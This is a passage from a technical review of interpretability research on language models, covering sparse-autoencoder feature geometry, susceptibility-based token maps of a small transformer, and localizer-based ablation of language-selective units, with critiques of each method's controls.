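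In the other test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. They measured its accuracy on the remaining features, weighting every lobe equally. As a control, they retrained the classifier with random directions in place of the real ones. Accuracy with the real directions was 74 standard deviations higher.

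These margins rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,384 features, even a weak relationship is many standard deviations from zero. If both groupings had two equal groups, shuffling would give the adjusted mutual information a standard deviation of about 0.00006. A margin of 954 standard deviations would then be a score of about 0.06, as when two groupings agree on 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, the same margin would be a score of about 0.16.

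The classifier's smaller margin is consistent with a much stronger result. Its test set has only about 3,300 features, which makes each standard deviation larger. If there were ten equal lobes, guessing would be 10% accurate and a standard deviation would be about half a percentage point, so a margin of 74 standard deviations would mean an accuracy near 50%. The two tests can differ this much because cosine similarity depends on every dimension of the directions, while a classifier can learn to rely on the few that separate the lobes. So a lobe may be easy to locate in the full space without being a compact, isolated cluster.

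### Why an SAE would produce some agreement anyway

Both controls remove all connection between a feature's direction and the texts on which it fires, but an SAE's architecture itself creates such a connection. A feature fires when w · h + b is above zero, where h is the model's activation vector and w is the feature's row in the encoder matrix. Two features with similar rows compute similar weighted sums of the entries of h, so they tend to fire together whatever those entries represent.

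The effect can be large even when the activations represent no concepts. Suppose the activation vectors are pure noise, spread equally in all directions, and two features each fire on 1% of them. If their rows are perpendicular, the features fire together on 0.01% of the vectors. If the rows have a cosine similarity of 0.5, they fire together on about 0.13%, which is 13 times as often and gives a phi of about 0.12.

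Real SAEs are more complicated. Li and colleagues tested decoder directions, which are usually related but not identical to the encoder rows. Training also penalizes using two features where one would do, which discourages similar features from firing on the same token. But they can still fire in the same block. The activation vectors of tokens from one document often share a component, and features that respond to that component will fire in the same documents.

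Making the random directions as unevenly spread as the real ones wouldn't solve this. Li and colleagues found that the real directions vary much more along some axes than others, but random directions with the same spread would still be unrelated to the lobes, and a classifier would still do no better than chance. A harder control has to recompute which features fire. For example, one could feed the SAE random vectors with the same overall spread as real activations and the same similarity within blocks, group the features again by joint firing, and repeat both tests. The real lobes would then need to match the directions better than these artificial ones do. Li and colleagues report no control of this kind.

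For each feature, they also found its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity and computed phi for each pair. At layer 12, close neighbors had clearly higher phi than random pairs. At layer 0 the difference was smaller, although the SAE had the same form and the texts were of the same kind. Something about the activations at layer 12 must therefore strengthen the relationship between cosine similarity and phi. It could be what the model has computed by then, but activations at the two layers also differ in simpler ways, such as how unevenly they are spread.

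Li and colleagues say that they haven't explained why the structure forms. They also tested only one kind of functional relationship, firing in the same texts, and didn't switch off a lobe to see how the model would change. Bricken and colleagues give a reason for caution. When they compared features in two copies of their small model, they found a pair with almost identical activations (a correlation of 0.98) whose direct effects on the output scores were negatively correlated. Both features strongly promoted the same single token, a period, and the negative correlation came from their small effects on all the other tokens.

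### SAEs on untrained transformers

A natural control is to train an SAE on a transformer that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia language models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

- the model as it was before its first training step;
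- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

Heap and colleagues then scored how easy it was to interpret 100 random features from each SAE. A language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then read more texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature activated on the marked tokens.

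In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the randomized networks overlapped. Only the version with a new random vector for every token scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained network scored higher than the randomized ones. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that their one-layer model was clearly easier to interpret than a random one.

The features themselves differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things. In the randomized models, most features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most sentences, and that a random network may largely preserve this sparsity. An SAE can then recover features for individual words, which are easy to explain.

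So a clear label on a point in a feature map is weak evidence that the model learned that feature. But Heap and colleagues measured how interpretable single features were, not how they were arranged, so their experiment doesn't show whether a transformer with random weights has lobes.

A random model might well have some lobes too. Features for "return" and for a curly bracket would fire in the same blocks because programmers use both, whatever the network does with them, so spectral clustering could find a code group. It is harder to predict whether the features in that group would also have similar directions. Random embeddings give "return" and the bracket unrelated vectors, but even random attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, which differ between code and chat. A random model that keeps the trained embeddings would be a stricter test, because those embeddings may already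 place programming words close together. If its lobes were as distinct as those of the trained model, the trained layers would have contributed little to them.

### Mendel's argument about the positions of features

The neighborhoods in feature maps also raise a theoretical problem. SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere slightly, but this does little harm because only a few are active at a time. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, any feature can have any direction, as long as the directions are far enough apart.

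Jake Mendel, whose essay Li and colleagues cite, argued in 2024 that this leaves out something important. In his thought experiment, you have a perfect SAE and can describe every feature and say exactly when it is active. Someone else uses your descriptions to build a copy of the activation space, but picks new, nearly perpendicular directions at random. According to the simple version of the hypothesis, the copy should be as good as the original. Mendel argued that the original has further structure. If the descriptions contained everything important, a UMAP plot of the directions would look random, but real plots show neighborhoods of related features. He also cited Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months too. A list of seven separate day features would not include that order.

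UMAP can produce striking shapes from almost equidistant points, so arguments based on its maps need some care. The fact that neighboring features have related meanings is better evidence than the shapes, and one can check it with cosine similarities alone.

One of the researchers who had found the circles replied that such shapes seemed rare. The team had checked 500 groups of features from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral-7B, a larger model. In Mistral-7B, only the days and the months were clearly interesting. The researcher added that the method might have missed other shapes because the team looked at two-dimensional plots, where people are more likely to notice a circle than a shape that needs four or five dimensions.

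Other readers questioned how much the hypothesis leaves out. Mendel had allowed that a more sophisticated version might also specify the correlations between features. But the angles between all pairs of directions determine the entire arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections of the whole space, so a version that includes these angles includes everything a UMAP plot of the directions could show. One reader proposed a more modest version, in which the total interference a feature receives matters but its source doesn't, and thought that the meaningful neighborhoods refute this version too.

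Bricken and colleagues had offered an explanation for the neighborhoods a year earlier. Features that fire on periods in different contexts all help to predict a space followed by a capital letter. If they should have similar effects on the output, it makes sense for them to produce similar neuron activations, and so to have similar directions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their earlier theory of superposition had left out features that share an effect. Shared effects explain why related features are close, but they don't obviously explain a circle.

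I think Mendel is right about the simple version of the hypothesis.

 

The angles between features clearly carry information about what the features mean, but this doesn't show that later layers use that information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### Features that tile a curve

Circles like the one for the days also affect how to read a cluster. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, color and the year. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the activations for such a concept lie along a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold. When they moved the activations step by step along this manifold, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

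An SAE can represent a curve only with straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways it can do so. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features acts as a coordinate system for the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers a separate section. In dilution, many features cover overlapping sections. They trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes and found that the outcome depended on how many features could be active at once. Capture was best at about four, while smaller numbers led to shattering and larger numbers to dilution.

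They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations and mostly found dilution. Some features for calendar years fired on every year with a particular last digit, and others fired on a particular decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion article from Goodfire, where much of the team works, gives an example for temperature. A feature labeled as cold weather fires at one end of the curve, and one labeled as extreme heat fires at the other. A reader of a feature map would probably take them for two separate concepts.

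Whether such pieces form a cluster can depend on how many of them there are. Suppose an SAE represents a circle, centered on zero, with twelve features placed like the hours on a clock. Neighboring features are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so a map would probably show a tight chain or ring. But four features at right angles can also reconstruct every point on the same circle, by combining the two nearest ones. Neighbors then have a cosine similarity of 0, about the same as two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, and opposite features have a similarity of −1. These similarities give no basis for placing the four features together on a map.

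Bhalla and colleagues tested whether one could recover such groups from similarities between features. They took the three most important features for each of three concepts, colors, days and temperature, and compared five measures. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to separate the three groups. The two measures that worked best both used joint firing. One was simply how often one feature fires when another does. The other was the Ising model from physics, in which the probability of a firing pattern is

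p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how directly two features affect each other's chances of firing, once the others are taken into account. Features that capture a curve together have positive values of J. Tiles have negative ones, because an activation in one section of the curve isn't in another. Both kinds of strong link indicate that the features belong together.

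A difference in scale may explain why this seems to conflict with the lobes, where direction and joint firing agreed. Li and colleagues divided thousands of features into a few broad groups, so a slight tendency could show up clearly, while Bhalla and colleagues needed to assign nine individual features correctly, which is also a small test. Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering features on cosine similarity, and a measure of joint firing produced nothing interesting when they tried it instead.

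Whether two features are positively or negatively correlated can also depend on the length of text over which one counts co-occurrences. Suppose seven features each fire on a different day of the week. Among tokens that name a day, with all days equally common, any two of the features have a phi of −0.17 because they never fire together. In blocks of 256 tokens, "Monday" and "Thursday" often appear in the same schedule or news report, so the phi between their features would probably be positive.

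Bhalla and colleagues also used the Ising model to search for groups without specifying a concept in advance. The search recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and revealed one they hadn't known about, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider this a workaround because a feature that takes part in several concepts blurs the groups.

### Browsing features without relying on UMAP

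The safest way to find what is near a given feature is to list its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity in the original space. This avoids the projection but gives no overview.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws a network beside the UMAP plot. The tool uses a method called ball mapper, which picks some features as centers and draws a ball of fixed radius around each, in the original space, until every feature is inside at least one ball. The tool shrinks the radius until no ball contains more than a set number of features, five by default. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Points that touch on a UMAP plot, by contrast, may have little in common.

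Yan and colleagues applied it to SAEs with 65,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2b. Two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbors in the original space. UMAP distorted this relationship, but the network kept the two features in the same node. Another node connected the food features to the animal features because it contained features for sugar, honey and bees. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters where the network showed several smaller ones.

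Setting a larger radius creates more links in the network, so Yan and colleagues' example of a path from mathematics to computer science is more informative if the path remains at a smaller radius. The tool shows only some of the features. A user starts from a list of concepts, such as animals or school subjects, and the tool retrieves features whose written explanations resemble them. At every layer Yan and colleagues examined, a search for "fox" returned features about Fox News, and the nearest neighbor was a feature for wolves. Like the map of SmolLM2, the selection depends on the quality of the explanations, which they name as the main limitation.

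## The "body plan" in a map of a small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) mapped pieces of text instead of units or features. They used UMAP to arrange 260,000 tokens, each in its context, by how a small language model responds to them. The points form a long striped body with a fin on its lower back. They call this shape the "rainbow serpent", describe its head, tail, back and belly, and write of the model's "body plan". In maps from successive stages of training, the serpent thickens and develops its fin.

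The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLPs. Each point on the map is one occurrence of a token that the model has to predict from the tokens before it. Sixteen numbers, one per attention head, determine the point's position. The points don't represent neurons or places in the network.

UMAP uses only the distances between these lists of 16 numbers, and the distances stay the same if we renumber the heads. The map therefore can't show where in the model anything happens.

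### What susceptibility measures

The 16 numbers are susceptibilities, a measure that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*. Suppose we make many small random changes to the weights of one head only. After each change, we record the model's average loss on ordinary text and its loss on one particular token, which is high when the model gives that token a low probability. If the changes that raise the average loss tend to raise this token's loss even more, the token has a negative susceptibility for that head. If those changes tend to raise the token's loss less than the average, or to lower it, the susceptibility is positive.

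For a token y in context x, the formula is

χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

where w\* stands for the trained weights, w for the changed weights, L for the average loss and ℓ for the loss on y. The covariance is taken over changes to one head, drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²).

The first term favors changes that keep the loss low, and the second favors small ones. Baker and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. They sampled the changes with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise.

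The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a slight increase in how often the token appears in the text, which replaces L with L + h(ℓ − L) for a small h. Differentiating the average of L(w) − L(w\*) with respect to h gives −nβ times the covariance, and dividing by nβ gives the formula.

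In this made-up example, three changes to a head raise the average loss by 1, 2 and 3 units.

| Token | Change in its loss | Minus the average change | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.67 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −2, −3 | 0.67 |
| C | −1, −2, −3 | −2, −4, −6 | 1.33 |

Wang and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head "expressing" the token, which means helping to predict it, and a positive value as the head "suppressing" it. That fits A and C, but B also has a positive value even though the head has no effect on it. Subtracting the mean over all tokens, as they do before running UMAP, doesn't solve this, because susceptibilities already average zero over the training text. A positive value may therefore only mean that a token depends on the head less than most tokens do.

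### Why the serpent is long and thin

The first principal component runs from the serpent's tail to its head. It explained 98.81% of the variance after 900 training steps and 95.19% at the end, after 49,900 steps. Tokens near the serpent's head have high susceptibilities for nearly all the attention heads, and tokens near the tail have low ones.

Wang and colleagues rescaled the values for each head to have the same variance. The first principal component held 95.19% of the total variance, and the second held 2.62%. If every pair of heads had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be (1 + 15r)/16, so 95.19% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The cloud of points is about six times as long as it is wide in the original 16 dimensions, so its long shape doesn't depend on UMAP. At step 900, it was at least nine times as long as it was wide.

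The first component may reveal little about the model's internal organization, though. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found that the first component held 71% of the variance. Its share rose to 87% when they changed the weights with Gaussian noise that ignored the loss. They removed this component before looking for clusters because it describes variation common to all tokens.

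In Baker and colleagues' data, the axis separates word endings and closing brackets from spaces and the beginnings of words. They suggest that the model has learned to divide text into words. They also found very little correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, so the axis doesn't simply sort tokens by how hard they are to predict.

### The stripes

The colors show eight types of token, such as word beginnings, word endings, numbers and brackets. As with the lobes of SAE features, the positions don't depend on the colors, so the stripes are evidence that tokens of the same type tend to have similar susceptibilities.

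Some stripes depend on very small differences. The streak of numbers, for example, corresponds only to the fifth principal component, which accounts for 0.28% of the variance. The difference may be real, but its prominence on the map doesn't measure its size.

Wang and colleagues suggest that each type of token relies on a different, partly overlapping set of heads. The map can't show whether this is true. Some similarity would be expected anyway, because two occurrences of "the" share the same output weights, and one streak consists entirely of that word.

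### The thickening belly

The belly consists of tokens that the model can predict because they repeat earlier text. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, the model can look up what followed the first "the" and predict "cat". This usually involves two kinds of attention head, which together form an induction circuit. A previous-token head in an early layer records which token came before each position, and an induction head in a later layer uses this record to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed.

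At step 9,000, the colors were still mixed between back and belly. By step 17,500, the repeated tokens had moved to the belly and word endings to the back. The share of variance along the second principal component among the repeated tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period. Earlier studies of this model, which directly measured what its heads attend to, also found that most of the growth in induction happened between about steps 8,500 and 17,500. Those measurements support the date of the thickening independently of the map.

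Baker and colleagues linked the second component to the induction circuit without using UMAP. They analyzed each layer separately in four copies of the model with different random starting weights, and in every copy the component separated the induction circuit's heads from the others. In the joint analysis used for the serpent, the component mostly separates the first layer from the second, and the induction circuit stands out less clearly. The direction from back to belly is therefore related to induction but also reflects the difference between layers.

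Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the link in *Patterning* by retraining the model. They gave a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 to the loss on tokens with strongly negative values on the second component, most of which are such repetitions. With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed, and the second component accounted for 0.98% of the variance, compared with 2.96% at the normal weight of 1.

With a weight of 4, the models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. But the second component explained 2.16% of the variance, less than at the normal weight. The serpent's width is therefore a poor measure of the circuit's strength. These percentages come from one training run per weight, so some of the difference may be chance.

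### The spacing fin

The fin consists of spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines, that follow a run of other spacing tokens. The runs get longer toward the fin's outer edge, up to several hundred tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them.

The fin depends on UMAP more than any other trait does. It isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance. Its tokens instead form a dense cluster in the middle of the head, so the differences that separate them from other tokens must lie mainly in the remaining 1.6%. As with the streak of numbers, we can infer little from the fin's size on the map.

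Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure and makes the density of points look more even than it is. They therefore rely on large-scale patterns and on which points are close together. They varied the number of neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and the minimum spacing from 0 to 0.5, and disregarded any pattern that didn't appear in every map. This rules out patterns that depend on a particular setting, but not distortions common to all UMAP runs. They don't report neighbor recall.

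They have evidence for the fin that doesn't involve UMAP. For each head, they calculated the average susceptibility of spacing tokens that follow runs of at least a given length. The averages shift as the runs get longer, so the model's response to a space depends on how many spaces came before it.

That isn't yet evidence of counting, because another space is very likely after a long run of spaces, and the model could become more certain with each one without keeping a count. Showing that it counts would require testing whether its predictions distinguish, say, 8 spaces from 12, and which heads it needs for this. Wang and colleagues say they don't have a complete explanation of the mechanism.

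All four copies of the model have a fin. In two of them, a cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the body during training. In the copy shown in the main figure, this cluster later rejoined the body and became the fin. The other two copies formed a fin without this separation, so it isn't a necessary step.

### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tried to prevent the fin from forming. They shortened every run of spaces in the training text to a single space, trained a new model, and mapped its responses to the original text. The tokens that had formed the fin now spread out toward the tail. The new model was slightly worse than the original on ordinary text but nearly as good on text without long runs of spaces, so the change did little harm elsewhere. This is the best evidence that the fin depends on what the model learned, because both maps show responses to the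 same original text.

They then tried to grow a fin by replacing a random half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. In the new model's map, a fin of brackets extended from the serpent's head, with its tokens ordered by the number of brackets before them.

This experiment is less convincing because the second map used the modified text, which included long runs of brackets that were rare or absent in the original map. New kinds of text can add new groups of points whatever the model has learned. Wang and Murfet don't show a map of the original model on the same modified text. If that map also had a fin, the retraining would have contributed little.

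### Clusters found without the map

In their later work, Gordon and colleagues call UMAP "purely illustrative" and base their claims on groups found in the original space. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbors. They searched for groups with low conductance, meaning only a small share of a group's links lead outside it. Randomly chosen groups have a conductance of about 1. The search found 510 groups that met their criteria.

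Some of these groups separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk used for multiplication is in a different group from one used to mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Conversely, one group contains different letters used as variable names after a multiplication sign. Token identity alone can't explain these groups, so compared with most of the serpent's stripes, they are better evidence that the heads respond to the grouped tokens in similar ways.

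Gordon and colleagues also compared the groups with the features of SAEs trained on the larger Pythia-70M. For 259 of the 510 groups, they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the group's sampled tokens. Most of these features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other groups. The two methods therefore find some of the same distinctions, although one starts from changes to the weights and the other from activations.

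The groups from Pythia-14M also held together in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But new searches found only 241 to 358 groups in each of those models. Gordon and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to sample the weights of larger models well, or that larger models respond to more patterns, which blurs the groups. All the models were trained on the same text collection, so the agreement doesn't show that models trained on other text would form the same groups.

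### Doubts about the measurement

The distances between points are only as reliable as the susceptibilities. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) criticizes the sampling used for a closely related measure. In Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji, Wang and Sun limited this movement enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except that limit.

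Their test doesn't cover the serpent's model, but the same question applies to it. With γ = 300, a weight that hardly affects the loss varies with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058, while most of GPT-2's weights start training with a standard deviation of 0.02. Susceptibilities may therefore partly describe models that behave quite differently from the trained one.

The Gaussian control partly addresses this criticism. Plain noise produced 288 groups, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. If the samples for Pythia-14M had reflected only the limit on size, the noise should have given much the same results. The loss therefore did affect the samples, but this doesn't show that the changes were small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

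How susceptibilities relate to what the heads do is also unclear. Baker and colleagues tested two heads on two kinds of text and found a negligible correlation between each token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they switched the head off. They take this as a sign that susceptibility adds new information. It also means that neighboring tokens on the serpent need not depend on the same heads in an ablation test.

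### What the anatomical words add

The words are useful as names, because "fin" is shorter than "spacing tokens that follow many other spacing tokens" and gave Wang and Murfet a definite target for retraining. The comparison with embryology also has a basis in method. Biologists use UMAP to plot cells by their gene activity, and this map uses it to plot tokens in context by their 16 susceptibilities.

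But the serpent's fin and belly are groups of text samples, not parts of the model in the way that organs are parts of an embryo. Wang and Murfet removed the fin by changing what the model learned rather than by cutting out part of it. The serpent's outline also depends on the viewing angle, since the published figure is one view of a three-dimensional map. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it would swap the head and tail.

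"Body plan" also suggests a design that develops from within. The four copies have strikingly similar maps, although different heads perform induction in each. This similarity could come from their shared architecture and training text, and from the maps showing the same kinds of text. The retraining experiments suggest that the training text determines much of the plan, since removing one pattern from it removed the fin.

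The vocabulary has since been applied to larger models. *Interesting examples*, a page on the project's companion website, describes two kinds of comma in Pythia-160M as having separated into "lobes" and newlines as forming a structure at the "posterior end". These lobes are groups of tokens, whereas Li and colleagues' lobes are groups of SAE features. Neither kind is a part of the network in the way that a brain lobe is a part of the brain.

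## Language-selective units found without any map

Researchers can also look for groups of related units without mapping them. They choose units by what the units respond to, switch them off, and check which abilities the model loses. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary language models, using a method from neuroscience called a functional localizer.

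Neuroscientists define the brain's language network by its responses rather than its anatomy. They scan people reading sentences and strings of made-up words, then select the places that respond more strongly to the sentences.

### How the localizer selects units

AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "frot" and "elibonce", from the brain studies. They cut each one to at most 12 tokens, because tokenizers split many words, especially made-up ones, into several pieces.

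They then recorded every unit's activation at the last token, at the output of each layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total. Since the output of a layer is the residual stream, these units are the same 4,096 coordinates measured at 32 depths.

Each unit's score is a t-value, as in the verb-noun maps, here computed with Welch's formula:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

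Here m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes of the unit's activation for sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked all of a model's units together and kept the highest-scoring 0.125% to 1%. For a model the size of Llama-3-8B, 1% is 1,310 units.

### What the models lose

The study covers 18 models, 10 of which took part in the language experiments. AlKhamissi and colleagues set the selected units to zero and tested the models on two benchmarks of grammar (SyntaxGym and BLiMP) and one of general language understanding (GLUE). For comparison, they removed equally many units drawn at random from the rest, with three draws per model. Averaging their published scores over the ten models and three benchmarks gives:

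| Share of units removed | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

On BLiMP, where a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, removing the 1% of units most selective for language lowered average accuracy from 83% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language-selective units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When a random 1% of its units were removed instead, it still completed the sentence correctly.

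### Why a grid adds nothing

The localizer never uses a unit's index, and the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. In Llama-3-8B, the top 1% is an average of 41 units per layer. If we placed 41 units at random on a 64 by 64 grid, only one or two pairs would touch, and the drawing would show scattered dots. We could also place the same units on adjacent squares and get a solid patch. Both drawings describe the same network, removing the units has the same effect in both cases, and neither drawing adds any information to a list of the units.

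A set of units can therefore matter for a shared function without being grouped together in space. Rathi and colleagues apply the same contrast to TopoLM, whose units do have positions. Layers do have an order, however, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the language-selective units are more common in some layers than in others, which a bar chart is enough to show.

### Whether the units are just those with large activations

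Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer a different explanation for the damage. They argue that a method based on activation differences will tend to select the outlier coordinates of the residual stream, which models depend on heavily. Setting those coordinates to zero would wreck the model even if it had no language network.

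The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks because, as with the verb-noun maps, a unit's t-value doesn't depend on the scale of its activations. For example, a unit that averages 1.2 for sentences and 1.0 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has the same t-value (4.4) as one that averages 24 and 20 with a standard deviation of 10. Large activations alone don't get a unit selected, but if an outlier does respond differently to the two kinds of text, removing it does far more damage than removing an ordinary unit.

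In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested the outlier explanation and the stability of the selected set. They applied the localizer to seven models, using grammatical and ungrammatical versions of sentences for 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they split the 1,000 sentence pairs in half and used each half to select the top 1% of units. On average, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units. When they arbitrarily labeled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%, about what two random sets would share.

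If the method just picked the units with the largest activations, it would have picked much the same units under the arbitrary labels. The selection therefore reflects a real difference between the two kinds of sentence. Some of the selected units may still be outliers, and the control doesn't measure how much of the damage those outliers cause.

AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't report the overlap between halves of their own stimuli, but they showed that the selected units also preferred new sentences to arithmetic, computer code and new non-words.

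Neurons that respond strongly don't necessarily have a strong effect, either. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) audits 17 models, comparing units that respond to Chinese with units that respond to English. Ranking neurons by activation size gave different sets from ranking them by estimated effect on the loss. Some language-specific structure appeared in most models under either ranking, but which language it favored depended on the ranking.

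### Whether random units are a fair comparison

AlKhamissi and colleagues matched the random sets to the selected ones only in number. The selected units are concentrated in certain layers, while the random ones are spread over all of them. Because the units are coordinates of the residual stream, the localizer can also select the same coordinate in many consecutive layers, and zeroing it in each of them stops later layers from restoring it. A random draw will usually include a given coordinate in only one or two layers, so later layers can write to it again.

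A fairer control would shuffle the coordinate indices once and use the same shuffle in every layer, which preserves the number of units per layer and the repetition across layers. It should also match the sizes of the activations.

Removing random units can also seriously reduce performance. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the score by less than 1 point on average, but removing a random 1% lowered it by 9.5. None of the other nine models lost more than 3 points. The large drop in Gemma-2B may have occurred because one of the draws included a few units essential to the model.

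The gap was smaller in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' ablations. Setting the top 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. When 5% of units were removed, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for the top units and 12.7 for random ones, so most of the drop no longer depended on which units were removed.

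They also replaced activations with an average instead of zero. The drops were then 7.9 points for selected units and 5.8 for random ones. They used one average over all units and layers, whereas mean ablation usually gives each unit its own average. Their average was close to zero in five of the seven models, so the test doesn't settle Hanna and colleagues' objection that zeroing gives units values they rarely have in normal use.

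### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers on ten models trained to follow instructions. For reasoning, they contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, they contrasted 10 stories about a person with a false belief and 10 about an outdated photograph or other record.

Three of the ten models showed signs of specialized units for reasoning, and four showed signs of them for theory of mind. Averaged over all ten, removing the selected units lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing random ones. Accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 37.5% to 34.3% without the selected units and to 35.7% without random ones. On questions about beliefs, it fell from 64.9% to 60.0% without the selected units and to 60.1% without random ones.

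The small number of stories may explain the second result. The localizer always returns 1% of the units, even if the contrast is meaningless. With 10 stories of each kind, about 1% of units that have no preference will score above 2.6 by chance. A unit whose averages really differ by one standard deviation would be expected to score only about 2.2. With 240 stimuli of each kind, the same unit would score about 11. The theory-of-mind set may therefore contain many units selected by chance.

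Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, testing 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Removing the top units did no more damage than removing random ones. Removing units selected by the arithmetic localizer even hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. These results call the causal relevance of such localizers into question, although the study used the same 20 stories as the original study. Two of the original researchers took part.

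Jamaa and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring units, which they expected to be uninvolved. This lowered performance on mathematics questions more than removing the top units did. This result is less surprising than they suggest, because the lowest t-values are negative. Units with strongly negative values respond more to the control condition, so they are selective too.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a language model to write 100 new stimuli per condition, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intentions. With this larger set, they did find causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. But they compared these units with the least active units rather than random ones, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Jamaa and colleagues.

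### Swapping activations instead of deleting them

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did not use zeroing in the main experiment of *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is".

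They scored every hidden MLP neuron by attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output depends on that activation. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

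To test these neurons, they ran the model on a different task and replaced the neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in that task's pair, so the replacement values were ones the neurons take in normal use. This also measures the effect directly, while attribution patching only estimates it, sometimes poorly, as McCann found in Pythia-70m.

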